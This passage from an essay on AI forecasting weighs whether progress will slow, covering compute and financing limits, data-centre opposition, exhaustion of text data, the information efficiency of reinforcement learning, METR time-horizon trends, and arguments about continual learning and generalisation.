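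Electricity supply is harder to expand than chip orders, but it has not yet stopped the largest projects. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. AI uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip.

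### Who pays

In 2026 the companies were shorter of chips and buildings than of money. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion that year and still fall short of demand for compute. The hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% by May.

The compute shortage has raised Anthropic's costs. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the company's stock-market filing that revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before, and mainly blamed compute it had to buy under expensive short-term contracts. The loss looks worse than it was because it included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Most of the $23.3 billion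 net loss came from an accounting charge on convertible notes.

Revenue growth matters more for future compute. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, revenue would multiply by 4.7 in a year, slightly more than the fourfold yearly growth in the company's compute spending. If revenue growth settles below about 41% a quarter, the rate that would match that spending growth, compute will take up a growing share of revenue unless the company spends less or raises more from investors. Compute and infrastructure already cost it nearly $10 billion in the third quarter.

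Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) lists another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments that the total leaves out. Such commitments make a slowdown less likely in the next few years, because suppliers can rely on them when building capacity. But Anthropic will still owe the money if demand for AI disappoints.

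Investors have been willing to lend on this scale. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind one Anthropic project, announced when the company's revenue was below $9 billion a year. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that sum if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest part of the debt Broadcom backs pays 5.75% interest and the unbacked part pays 8.5%, although part of the gap is because the backed lenders are also repaid first. Google gave similar support for five data centres. Epoch concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

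The Information's account of an industry panel took the opposite view, that capital rather than compute is becoming the main bottleneck. It put the possible cost of the data centres the world may want by 2030 at nearly $7 trillion. Both views could be right if they refer to different years, since success in raising $50 billion is weak evidence that anyone could raise a hundred times as much. The largest cloud companies were already on course to spend more on equipment in the third quarter of 2026 than their businesses generated in cash, so further growth will depend increasingly on lenders.

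The guarantees are also vulnerable to a fall in demand for AI, which would hurt the guarantors along with the borrowers, because Broadcom and Google make money when AI companies buy more chips. Falling share prices in autumn 2026 were a mild warning of this. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, fell 5.5% on 5 November (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026), and chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). A fall like this doesn't switch off existing chips, but if it lasts, it makes the next round of data centres more expensive to finance, which would affect models perhaps one to three years later.

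### Permission to build

Data centres also need the consent of the people who live near them. According to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026), American voters sided against the industry in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November 2026. A large site takes two or three years to build, so these votes will mostly affect compute in 2028 and later. Developers can often look for another town, and as long as some places welcome them, local opposition is more likely to add cost and delay than to stop the growth of compute. Any delays would add to lead times that are already getting longer.

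National legislation could take effect faster. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026), the bill would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the Congress that meets in January 2027. Democrats will control both houses, and strong AI legislation has become much more likely, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026), although it would still need President Trump's signature.

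An enforced pause is the only cause considered here that could halt large training runs within months, even if money and chips were available. Its effect on robots and video would depend on how Congress defined advanced AI. A narrow law might stop the most capable agents without affecting video generators or warehouse robots. A pause would also leave chips and knowledge in place, so progress could be unusually fast once it ended. A pause with an end date would produce a lull in the strict sense more reliably than a shortage of money would.

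### Transformative by about 2030, or slower

Because of these limits, several writers have concluded that either AI will become transformative by around 2030 or progress will slow. Recent progress has depended on multiplying the inputs every year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The industry's yearly spending is already close to 1% of world output, and another tenfold rise would take it close to 10%. Nobody will spend that much on a useful product with ordinary returns. AI would have to earn a large part of the world's income, or make the world economy grow much faster, before the money for the next step ran out. If it can't, inputs will grow more slowly from then on, and a breakthrough will become less likely in any given year.

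The LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that without a transformative commercial success, funding cannot sustain the current pace beyond about 2029, and that repeating this decade's increase in pretraining compute would then take until about 2050. In a comment, the post's author adds that returns to scale were always diminishing. Each equal gain takes a multiple of the previous compute, so slower spending delays further gains but does not end them.

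The argument is stronger as a claim about rates of growth than as a choice between two outcomes, because AI could be much more than an ordinary product without transforming the economy. Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold in a year without such a transformation, and revenue like this could finance several more years of growth, though at a declining rate. The three capabilities in Jay's forecast also require much less than transformative AI. An agent that can do a day's work, or a model that can make a film, could arrive well before 2030 and help pay for further development. Any of the three that has not arrived by then could still be a long way off.

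The usual reply is that efficiency gains could make up for slower spending. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the performance level. The compute-slowdown paper itself estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, though its 95% range is about twofold to 37-fold.

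Total spending has kept rising despite lower running costs because, as Axios pointed out, usage has grown faster than costs have fallen. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. The savings still let the same chips run more agents or generate longer videos, which matters for products that are expensive to run.

How far better algorithms can offset slower growth in training compute depends on whether finding them takes ever more experiments. If it doesn't, algorithms could keep improving 3.5-fold a year while compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold. Effective compute would then grow sevenfold a year instead of 14-fold, and going from 40-hour to 2,000-hour tasks would take about 28 months. If algorithmic progress slows along with compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, it would take 41 months. Algorithmic progress therefore partly offsets the slowdown in either case, but on these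 numbers it would not fully offset it unless researchers, or AI systems working for them, start finding improvements faster than before.

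## Text data and reinforcement learning as sources of progress

More chips help pretraining only if there is enough text to train on. A commenter on *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026* expected training runs costing more than $2 billion within two to four years, and thought these would use up most of the remaining human-written text at about the same time as companies ran out of chips they could buy at short notice. If those runs didn't produce an AI that could do research mostly by itself, and nobody could generate useful text in bulk, developers would put most of their compute into images and video. Models learn less from these per unit of compute, so competence might improve more slowly for years. Investors would then have less reason to fund the next model, which would slow progress further.

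Jay doubted it. Models needed far more examples than a human brain does, which left a lot of room to improve their sample efficiency (how much they learn from a given amount of data). AI could also write synthetic data, at least in subjects such as programming where a computer can test the result, and models could learn by acting in simulated environments. Other readers suggested having a model expand on each piece of text before training on it, or paying a billion people to write 100 pages each about what they know best. At 500 words a page, this would yield about 60 trillion tokens, several times what GPT-4 was trained on.

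The first reader accepted that such methods might work in principle but saw "no particular reason for all bottlenecks to be cleared just in time". This was a fair objection to every reply, because no one had yet shown that any of the methods worked at scale.

### How much text there is

Forecasts of when developers will run out of text have moved later. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) forecast that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. The same group at Epoch AI later raised its estimate of the supply. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and gave an 80% chance that developers would first use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

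Two findings explain most of the change. The earlier estimate had treated books, scientific papers and similar sources as about half of all high-quality text. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages, which are far more plentiful, could work better, and this raised the estimate fivefold. Models can also train on the same text several times without much harm, which raised it by another factor of two to five.

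The date also depends on how much text developers use for a model of a given size. For the best result from a fixed amount of compute, the usual rule is about 20 tokens per weight. With six operations per weight per token, a model trained on *D* tokens at that ratio needs

*C* = 6 × (*D*/20) × *D* = 0.3 *D*²

operations. For 300 trillion tokens this gives about 3 × 10²⁸. Villalobos and colleagues put it at 5 × 10²⁸, a level they expected in 2028. But smaller models are cheaper to run, so companies often "overtrain" them on more text than the rule suggests. Meta's Llama 3-70B had about ten times the usual ratio. If every developer used five times the ratio, the text would run out in 2027, and at a hundred times it would have run out in 2025.

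Developers have used much less compute than those projections assumed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. By the formula above, 10²⁶ operations would use about 18 trillion tokens at the standard ratio (6% of the estimated stock), or 58 trillion with tenfold overtraining (19%). The real figures could be higher, because many models use only some of their weights for each token and so can read more text with the same compute. They could also be lower, because the compute total includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, as *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out. A reply there noted that Anthropic's largest models may have exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Even so,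 most of these models seem very unlikely to have come close to using up the text.

Running out of new text would not stop progress at once. Developers could keep training larger models on the same text, and Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the gains could match those from up to a hundredfold increase in compute before levelling off. They thought progress beyond 2030 would need new methods, but expected companies to find some once data became scarcer than chips.

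### Pretraining stalled anyway

The commenter was right that pretraining would become a weaker source of progress for a while. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5, measured before reinforcement learning. Log-perplexity is the average of the −log *p* penalty used in pretraining, so lower is better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from training after pretraining.

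A shortage of text probably wasn't the reason. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the model underneath o3, so OpenAI could improve its pretraining when it was willing to pay for a larger model. Pretraining also recovered in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This would be very surprising if OpenAI had just run out of training data.

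The shape of the curve is uncertain despite the precision of those figures. OpenAI measured it on a small sample of its own code, so the result may not hold for other kinds of text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company also changed how it divides text into tokens, which can change the score even if the model's ability stays the same. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible.

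### Learning from scored attempts

Developers' next gains came from reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, which was close to two of Jay's three replies. This training starts with a pretrained model and many problems, each with an automatic check. For a programming problem, the model might receive a folder of code and a bug description, and the check would be a set of tests it can't see.

Suppose the model tries to fix the same bug eight times, and two of the attempts pass. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so the average is 0.25. In the simplest version of one common method, the algorithm subtracts this average from each score, leaving +0.75 for each pass and −0.25 for each failure. It then adjusts the weights so that every token in the passing attempts becomes slightly more likely and every token in the failing ones slightly less likely, in proportion to those numbers. The process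 repeats with the updated model on other problems.

The algorithm can't identify which tokens mattered, so it gives a pointless detour in a passing attempt as much credit as the line that fixed the bug. Only averaging over many attempts separates the two. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

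Reinforcement learning gets around the shortage of text because a model can attempt the same problem any number of times. Successful attempts can also serve as synthetic data for other models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model to reason largely through reinforcement learning, then used R1's written reasoning to train smaller models. In the review after 27 months, Jay judged that synthetic data had become the default in training language models, and called the failure to predict reasoning models "by far the biggest omission" from the forecast.

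Capabilities improved substantially even when pretraining loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but they scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. Anthropic did not test all these models under the same conditions, so differences of a few points may mean little, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

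Some people at the leading companies still regard pretraining as the more important source of progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that surprising new capabilities mainly come from progress on compression, which is another way of describing better prediction (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The figures for o3 are evidence against this view for 2024 and 2025, but it may be more accurate for 2026, when pretraining was improving again.

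### One bit per attempt

Reinforcement learning gives a model very little to learn from, as Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information if both answers were equally likely. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from seeing the next token of a text. Once the model has learned to predict most tokens, a typical one gives it about 3 bits.

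A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, however long the attempt was. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the average information in the result is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

This equals 1 when *p* is 50% but only 0.08 when *p* is 99%. A model that succeeds 99 times in 100 therefore learns very little from another attempt, and the last step to high reliability takes many attempts.

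The table divides these limits by the length of an attempt. Ord estimated the first three rows. The last row assumes that the number of tokens grows in proportion to the time a person would need.

| Kind of training | Tokens per result | Most a model can learn per token |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text, late in pretraining | 1 | 3 bits |
| Hard reasoning problem | 10,000 | 0.0001 bits |
| Task that takes a person 1.5 hours | 1 million | 0.000001 bits |
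| Task that takes a person 40 hours | 27 million | 0.00000004 bits |

Training on week-long tasks therefore takes a lot of compute and time. Suppose a developer has 1,000 such tasks and runs eight attempts at each before updating the model. One round uses about 213 billion tokens. Fifty rounds use almost 11 trillion, about as many as Ord estimates for GPT-4's pretraining. The results of all fifty rounds contain at most 400,000 bits of information. Late in pretraining, a model could get that much from about 130,000 tokens of text, roughly the length of a long novel.

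Time may be a bigger obstacle than cost. In pretraining, a computer can process all the words of a document at once because they already exist, but a model has to generate an attempt at a task one token at a time, because each step depends on the one before. At 100 tokens a second, 27 million tokens take about three days, not counting time for running programs or tests. Fifty rounds, one after another, would take five months. The technology writer Steve Newman, considering month-long projects, wrote that "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress." More chips allow more attempts in parallel but don't shorten any single attempt.

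These figures are upper limits, and they ignore how useful each bit is. The exact wording of a careless forum comment is almost useless to most users, while knowing whether a repair worked is nearly always useful. Developers can also reward partial success, for example by checking each stage of a project separately, although Ord doubts that a model could learn more than a few useful bits this way.

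Models may also be able to do week-long tasks without training on them. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes recent models that keep improving as they spend more compute on a task, even far beyond the most they ever spent on one task in training. If that continues, models trained on tasks of a few hours could also do some of the longer ones, which would greatly reduce the training needed. This is the best reason to doubt that the table sets a hard limit on agents.

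Such shortcuts may not provide breadth. Pretraining on the whole internet taught models about fashion and Ming dynasty politics along with whatever their developers cared about. Ord guesses that reinforcement learning mainly improves the skills that companies choose to train. DeepMind's earlier game-playing systems became superhuman at the games they practised, but practising one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Reinforcement learning is also harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Each new field may need its own training problems and checks, which cost money.

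### The case for a one-off gain

Despite its inefficiency, reinforcement learning produced fast progress after 2024, probably because companies had spent almost nothing on it before. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord studied two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Letting the model think for 100 times longer raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3 showed a similar rate, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

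The low information per attempt doesn't explain this slope by itself. If reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less efficient than pretraining, it would need 10,000 times more compute for the first gain, but each further tenfold increase in compute would help just as much as in pretraining. The returns get worse only if efficiency keeps falling during training, which could happen if the model has to train on longer and longer tasks.

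Scaling up reinforcement learning is worthwhile even with poor returns when it starts from very little compute. Let *r* be the compute for reinforcement learning divided by the compute for pretraining, so that total training compute is proportional to 1 + *r*. From each row to the next in the table below, *r* grows tenfold, which by Ord's estimate should improve the model as much as letting it think three times longer.

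| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|
| from 0.1% to 1% | 1.01-fold |
| from 1% to 10% | 1.09-fold |
| from 10% to 100% | 1.8-fold |
| from 100% to 1,000% | 5.5-fold |
| from 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2-fold |

The first two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning add almost nothing to total training compute, and the third less than doubles it. The fourth multiplies the total by more than five, and each later one by nearly ten. In July 2025, xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord thought the other leading companies were close behind, with perhaps one more tenfold increase available before the total rose steeply. A gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more reinforcement learning. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing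 every chip in xAI's data centre with five data centres and using five years of the world's electricity.

The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, applied this argument to agents. Time horizons had doubled about every 3.5 months since 2024, and every seven months before that. The post predicted that the pace would start slowing in 2026 and return to a doubling every seven months in 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute. Two years at the faster rate would still leave time horizons about ten times as long as under the old trend, putting the field two years ahead of it. Nothing in the argument predicts a recovery, so the slowdown would be lasting.

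Some evidence already supported gradual rather than explosive gains. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls having thought that a big increase in reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour time horizons by August 2025. Companies did increase it, but no very large jump followed.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions Ord's numbers, pointing out that OpenAI had removed the values from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, so he was measuring slopes from a few dots. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one comparison, at a much smaller scale than o1, a newer method improved more than twice as fast with added compute as an older one. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was still a tiny part of the cost.

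Ord also argues that much of the gain comes from letting models think longer, and companies pay for that thinking every time someone uses the model. In an early example, reinforcement learning made it worthwhile to think for about 30 times longer, and the extra thinking contributed more than the training. Epoch AI agrees but replies that these costs fall quickly, very roughly by a factor of five to ten a year for the same ability. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million and cost a third as much.

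### Did progress slow in 2026?

The expected slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when the best score on Epoch's capabilities index was still above the steep trend line for reasoning models.

Time horizons show a similar trend, with more noise. In January, Cotra forecast that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, up from about five for the version released ten weeks earlier. The 95% interval was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. But o3 had reached only 1.5 hours in April 2025, so even at the bottom of the interval, time horizons would have doubled about every five months between those two models, still faster than the earlier rate of every seven months.

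Part of the faster growth since 2024 may come from the measure itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes, while beyond that point difficulty rises steadily with length. A model's time horizon could therefore grow from three minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to grow from 30 minutes to five hours. This might exaggerate progress within that range, but it can't explain growth beyond it. Uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks is a smaller problem for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for it in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

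The best evidence for a slowdown came from the stricter standard of 80% success. One commenter under *METR Time Horizons* saw near-stagnation after GPT-4, a quick rise as reinforcement learning grew, and a return to the earlier slope after o3. Another noted that Opus 4.6 fell on the same line at 80%, despite its very strong result at 50%. A one-off gain would produce this pattern, but the evidence covers only a handful of models up to February. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported METR's results from a new task set that included much longer tasks. Measured progress on verifiable tasks was still exponential.

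The one-off gain may also have reached companies at different times. In a late 2026 comment in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist separated the index by company and found that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and then stayed constant. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic benefited from reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI, which helped keep the overall record rising. If so, that source of speed will disappear once every leading company has caught up. But if the gain were one-off, OpenAI's progress should have dropped back to its old rate after the jump, and it did not.

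Reinforcement learning could still improve models. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, did more reinforcement learning on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had already been trained extensively this way for programming. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports gains of five or six points on many benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 4, the hardest test listed, the score rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, still far below the 57.9% scored by GPT-6 Astra, the best model.

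The leading companies also didn't need anything like a millionfold increase. Ord put pretraining in 2025 at about 10²⁵ operations. Most Claude models of 2026 used less than ten times that for all their training, and some still set records. Kaplan credits better algorithms. But Lambert (2026) warns in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that post-training is quickly becoming too expensive for most researchers, as pretraining had by early 2023.

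The one-off argument also depended on pretraining staying weak, but pretraining got stronger in 2026. This makes the year a poor test of whether gains from reinforcement learning are fading, because gains from pretraining could have offset any decline. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell several times faster than before, yet improvement in its models' measured capabilities sped up much less. Reinforcement learning may have contributed less than in 2025, or loss on OpenAI's own code may be a poor predictor of what a finished model can do. The published data can't yet distinguish between these explanations.

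## Whether current learning methods have a ceiling

A learning method has a ceiling if it can't get past some level of ability however much compute and data developers give it. Further progress then requires a different method, whereas a shortage of chips, money or text slows progress only until the supply improves. Many people who expect a ceiling agree that language models will keep improving, but doubt that they will ever gain certain abilities that people have and most jobs require.

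In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, called himself an "LLM plateau-ist", meaning someone who expects large language models (LLMs) to stop improving before they can radically change the world. In June 2026 he added a note regretting the word "plateau". He pointed out that each new version of the chess program Stockfish easily beats the last, but every version would score 50% on a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia. Language models might likewise keep getting better at some things and stay bad at others that matter more. An index built from existing benchmarks could then rise for years without revealing the ceiling. Byrnes won't publish his full reasons because, if they are right, they could help people build dangerous AI sooner. His overall view is therefore hard to check, though he has defended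 parts of it in public.

Sceptics usually point to one or more of three weaknesses: models don't keep learning after release, they need far more examples than people do, and they generalize poorly beyond their training. A system could have any one of these without the others. For example, it might keep learning after release but still need far more examples than a person, or learn something from a single example but fail to retain it.

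### Learning on the job

Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current models lack this ability. Developers freeze the weights when training ends, so a model normally retains nothing from one conversation to the next. Developers could in principle keep adjusting the weights, but training on new material tends to damage older skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

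According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called this gap a "huge huge problem" in June 2025, and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), agreed several months later. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) illustrates the gap with a dinner conversation. A biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel objects that each lab prepares its slides differently and that each job contains hundreds of small tasks like this one, which change from day to day. He argues that building a training program for each would never be worthwhile, whereas a new employee learns them from a few words of correction.

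Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that a model with frozen weights can't learn continually by imitating people who do. Suppose a network is trained to imitate another program as that program learns the Atari game Breakout from scratch. The program learns by changing its weights over a million steps, but the imitator's weights are fixed after training. The imitator would therefore have to reproduce all that learning in its activations, the temporary values it computes while reading its input. Byrnes considers this impossible in practice.

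Byrnes's other example is a model whose developers have removed all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from its training data. They put several textbooks on the subject into its context window (the text it can take into account at once) and ask questions that go beyond the books. Byrnes predicts that it would fail. To produce each token, a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones during that pass. Understanding eigenvectors depends on understanding matrix multiplication, which depends on understanding matrices, and he thinks this chain is too long for a single pass. He also thinks writing notes wouldn't help, because the network, unlike a student's brain, wouldn't change as it worked through the material and would have to interpret the notes from scratch for every token.

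A commenter replied that the model could explain each new concept to itself in words that its early layers can use quickly, then build the next concept on that explanation. Reinforcement learning could train it to write such explanations and to notice when one fails. The commenter granted that this might be messy and extremely inefficient, but thought the way people developed linear algebra was too.

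As Byrnes points out, nobody has run the experiment, so both sides are guessing. His argument is most convincing for work that requires many new concepts that build on one another, such as founding a field of science. An agent learning where a company keeps its invoices and which customers pay late needs many new facts but hardly any new concepts, and frozen models already handle new facts in context quite well.

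### Notes as a substitute

Jay predicted in 2023 that, from 2024, models would train themselves on their own inputs and outputs at least daily. This had still not happened by the 27-month review under *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026*, where Jay called continual learning the forecast's biggest mistake and reasoning models its biggest omission. Jay has since argued, in replies on HunterJay's forum profile, that written notes can provide most of the benefit of continual learning without a theoretical breakthrough.

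After finishing a task, the model writes down what went wrong and what would have helped, and the next copy starts with those notes in its context window. Developers can train this skill by scoring two tasks together, so that a note raises the reward only if it helps on the second task. Jay gives the example of a newly invented board game, which Claude can play badly from the rules and a few sample games. A fresh copy that reads good notes on earlier mistakes should play better. Jay suggests that people can't work this way because they read about ten words a second and hold only a few things in mind, while a model reads something like 100,000 words a second and keeps them all available.

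The size of the context window limits how much experience a model can carry forward. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates how much work fits if the model records it as screenshots:

| Context window | Computer work it can hold |
|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | up to half an hour |
| 10 million tokens | about six hours |
| 10 billion tokens | about eight months |

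By early 2026, the best models typically had context windows of about 1 million tokens, which is far too small for complete recordings. Text and audio are more compact, and Epoch AI thinks about 40 million tokens might hold several months of experience in that form. Notes are smaller still, so a model that added 2,000 tokens of them a day would take 250 days to fill half of a million-token window. By then, its developer would probably have released a better model that could read and shorten the notes.

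Notes work only if the model can predict what will matter later, and some skills are hard to put into words. Written instructions for folding a shirt are of limited use to a person who has never done it, and probably to a robot. But for office work, notes look good enough that the lack of continual learning is a handicap rather than a ceiling. Some researchers are trying to update the weights with little computation. In February 2026 the company Sakana published a method in which a second network takes in a document and immediately outputs a small set of weight changes, with no separate training run. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, because it stores information without building new understanding on top of it.

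### Learning from few examples

People learn many skills from little practice. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) compares the 50 supervised hours its writer needed for a Florida driving licence with the more than 200 million miles Waymo's driverless cars have covered on real roads. At 30 miles an hour, those miles would take about 6.7 million hours, or about 130,000 times as long as the writer practised. The comparison overstates the gap, because a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning to see and move, and the cars kept collecting miles long after they could drive. But even if it overstates the gap a thousandfold, Waymo's cars still needed over a hundred times as much practice as the writer.

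The gap for language is similar. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words by age 20, or roughly 290 million tokens. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations at the standard ratio of tokens to parameters processes about 18 trillion tokens, around 60,000 times as many.

Within a single context window, however, models can pick up a new pattern from a handful of examples, often about as efficiently as a person, according to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026). But this learning disappears when the session ends, and lasting training needs enormous amounts of data. Jay grants that inefficiency also limits the use of notes, since a model might fill its context window before it has seen enough examples to understand something well.

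Poor sample efficiency makes progress expensive, but it imposes a ceiling only where data run out. Language models overcame a sample-efficiency gap of perhaps 60,000-fold because the text they needed was already on the internet. No comparable collection exists of first-person video of household chores, so startups are paying people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry.

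### Going beyond the training data

The boldest argument for a ceiling, made by Ruthenis (2025) in *A Bear Case*, is that a language model can solve only problems whose solutions were in its training data and problems very similar to those. A model might manage only one of two tasks that look so alike that any person who could do one could do the other. On this view, more training lets the model solve more problems but leaves gaps between them. Long tasks are especially hard because each step takes the model further from the patterns it memorized.

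On this basis, Ruthenis predicted in March 2025 that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. Reinforcement learning would produce reliable tools for particular tasks, but would help little in fields where answers aren't easy to check. Reports of AI making discoveries by itself would keep appearing but turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. In the 2030s language models would be useful tools, but current methods would have produced neither AGI nor agents with broad abilities. Ruthenis added that if AI solved mathematics, all the other predictions might fail.

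Experiments on small models give mixed evidence about whether learning to predict teaches a model how something works. In 2022, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and found that its internal activity represented the board, which it had never seen. In a later study, a transformer learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but the map recovered from the model was full of nonsensical routes. Training on prediction can therefore produce real understanding, but high test scores on familiar problems don't show that it has.

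Patel points out that AI companies pay doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and that a whole industry sells the companies practice environments for skills such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, when programmers tried to write down specialists' knowledge as rules. Patel argues that this preparation would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job the way people do, without rehearsing every program they might one day use.

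Robotics is his clearest example. With very little practice, a person can operate today's robots by remote control and do useful work, so the hardware must already be good enough for those jobs. But nobody has built software that learns like the human operator, so companies have to visit a thousand different homes to collect data on picking up dishes and folding laundry.

The spending is good evidence about current models but weaker evidence of a ceiling. A company that expected much better learners in three years would still want to sell software that could use Excel now. Patel also accepts that it makes sense to teach a common skill once and copy it to every user. The remote-control argument shows that a human-like learner would be enough for useful robots, but not that robots need one, since data from enough homes might also work. Patel himself expects AGI within a decade or two.

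### Would a new method arrive in time?

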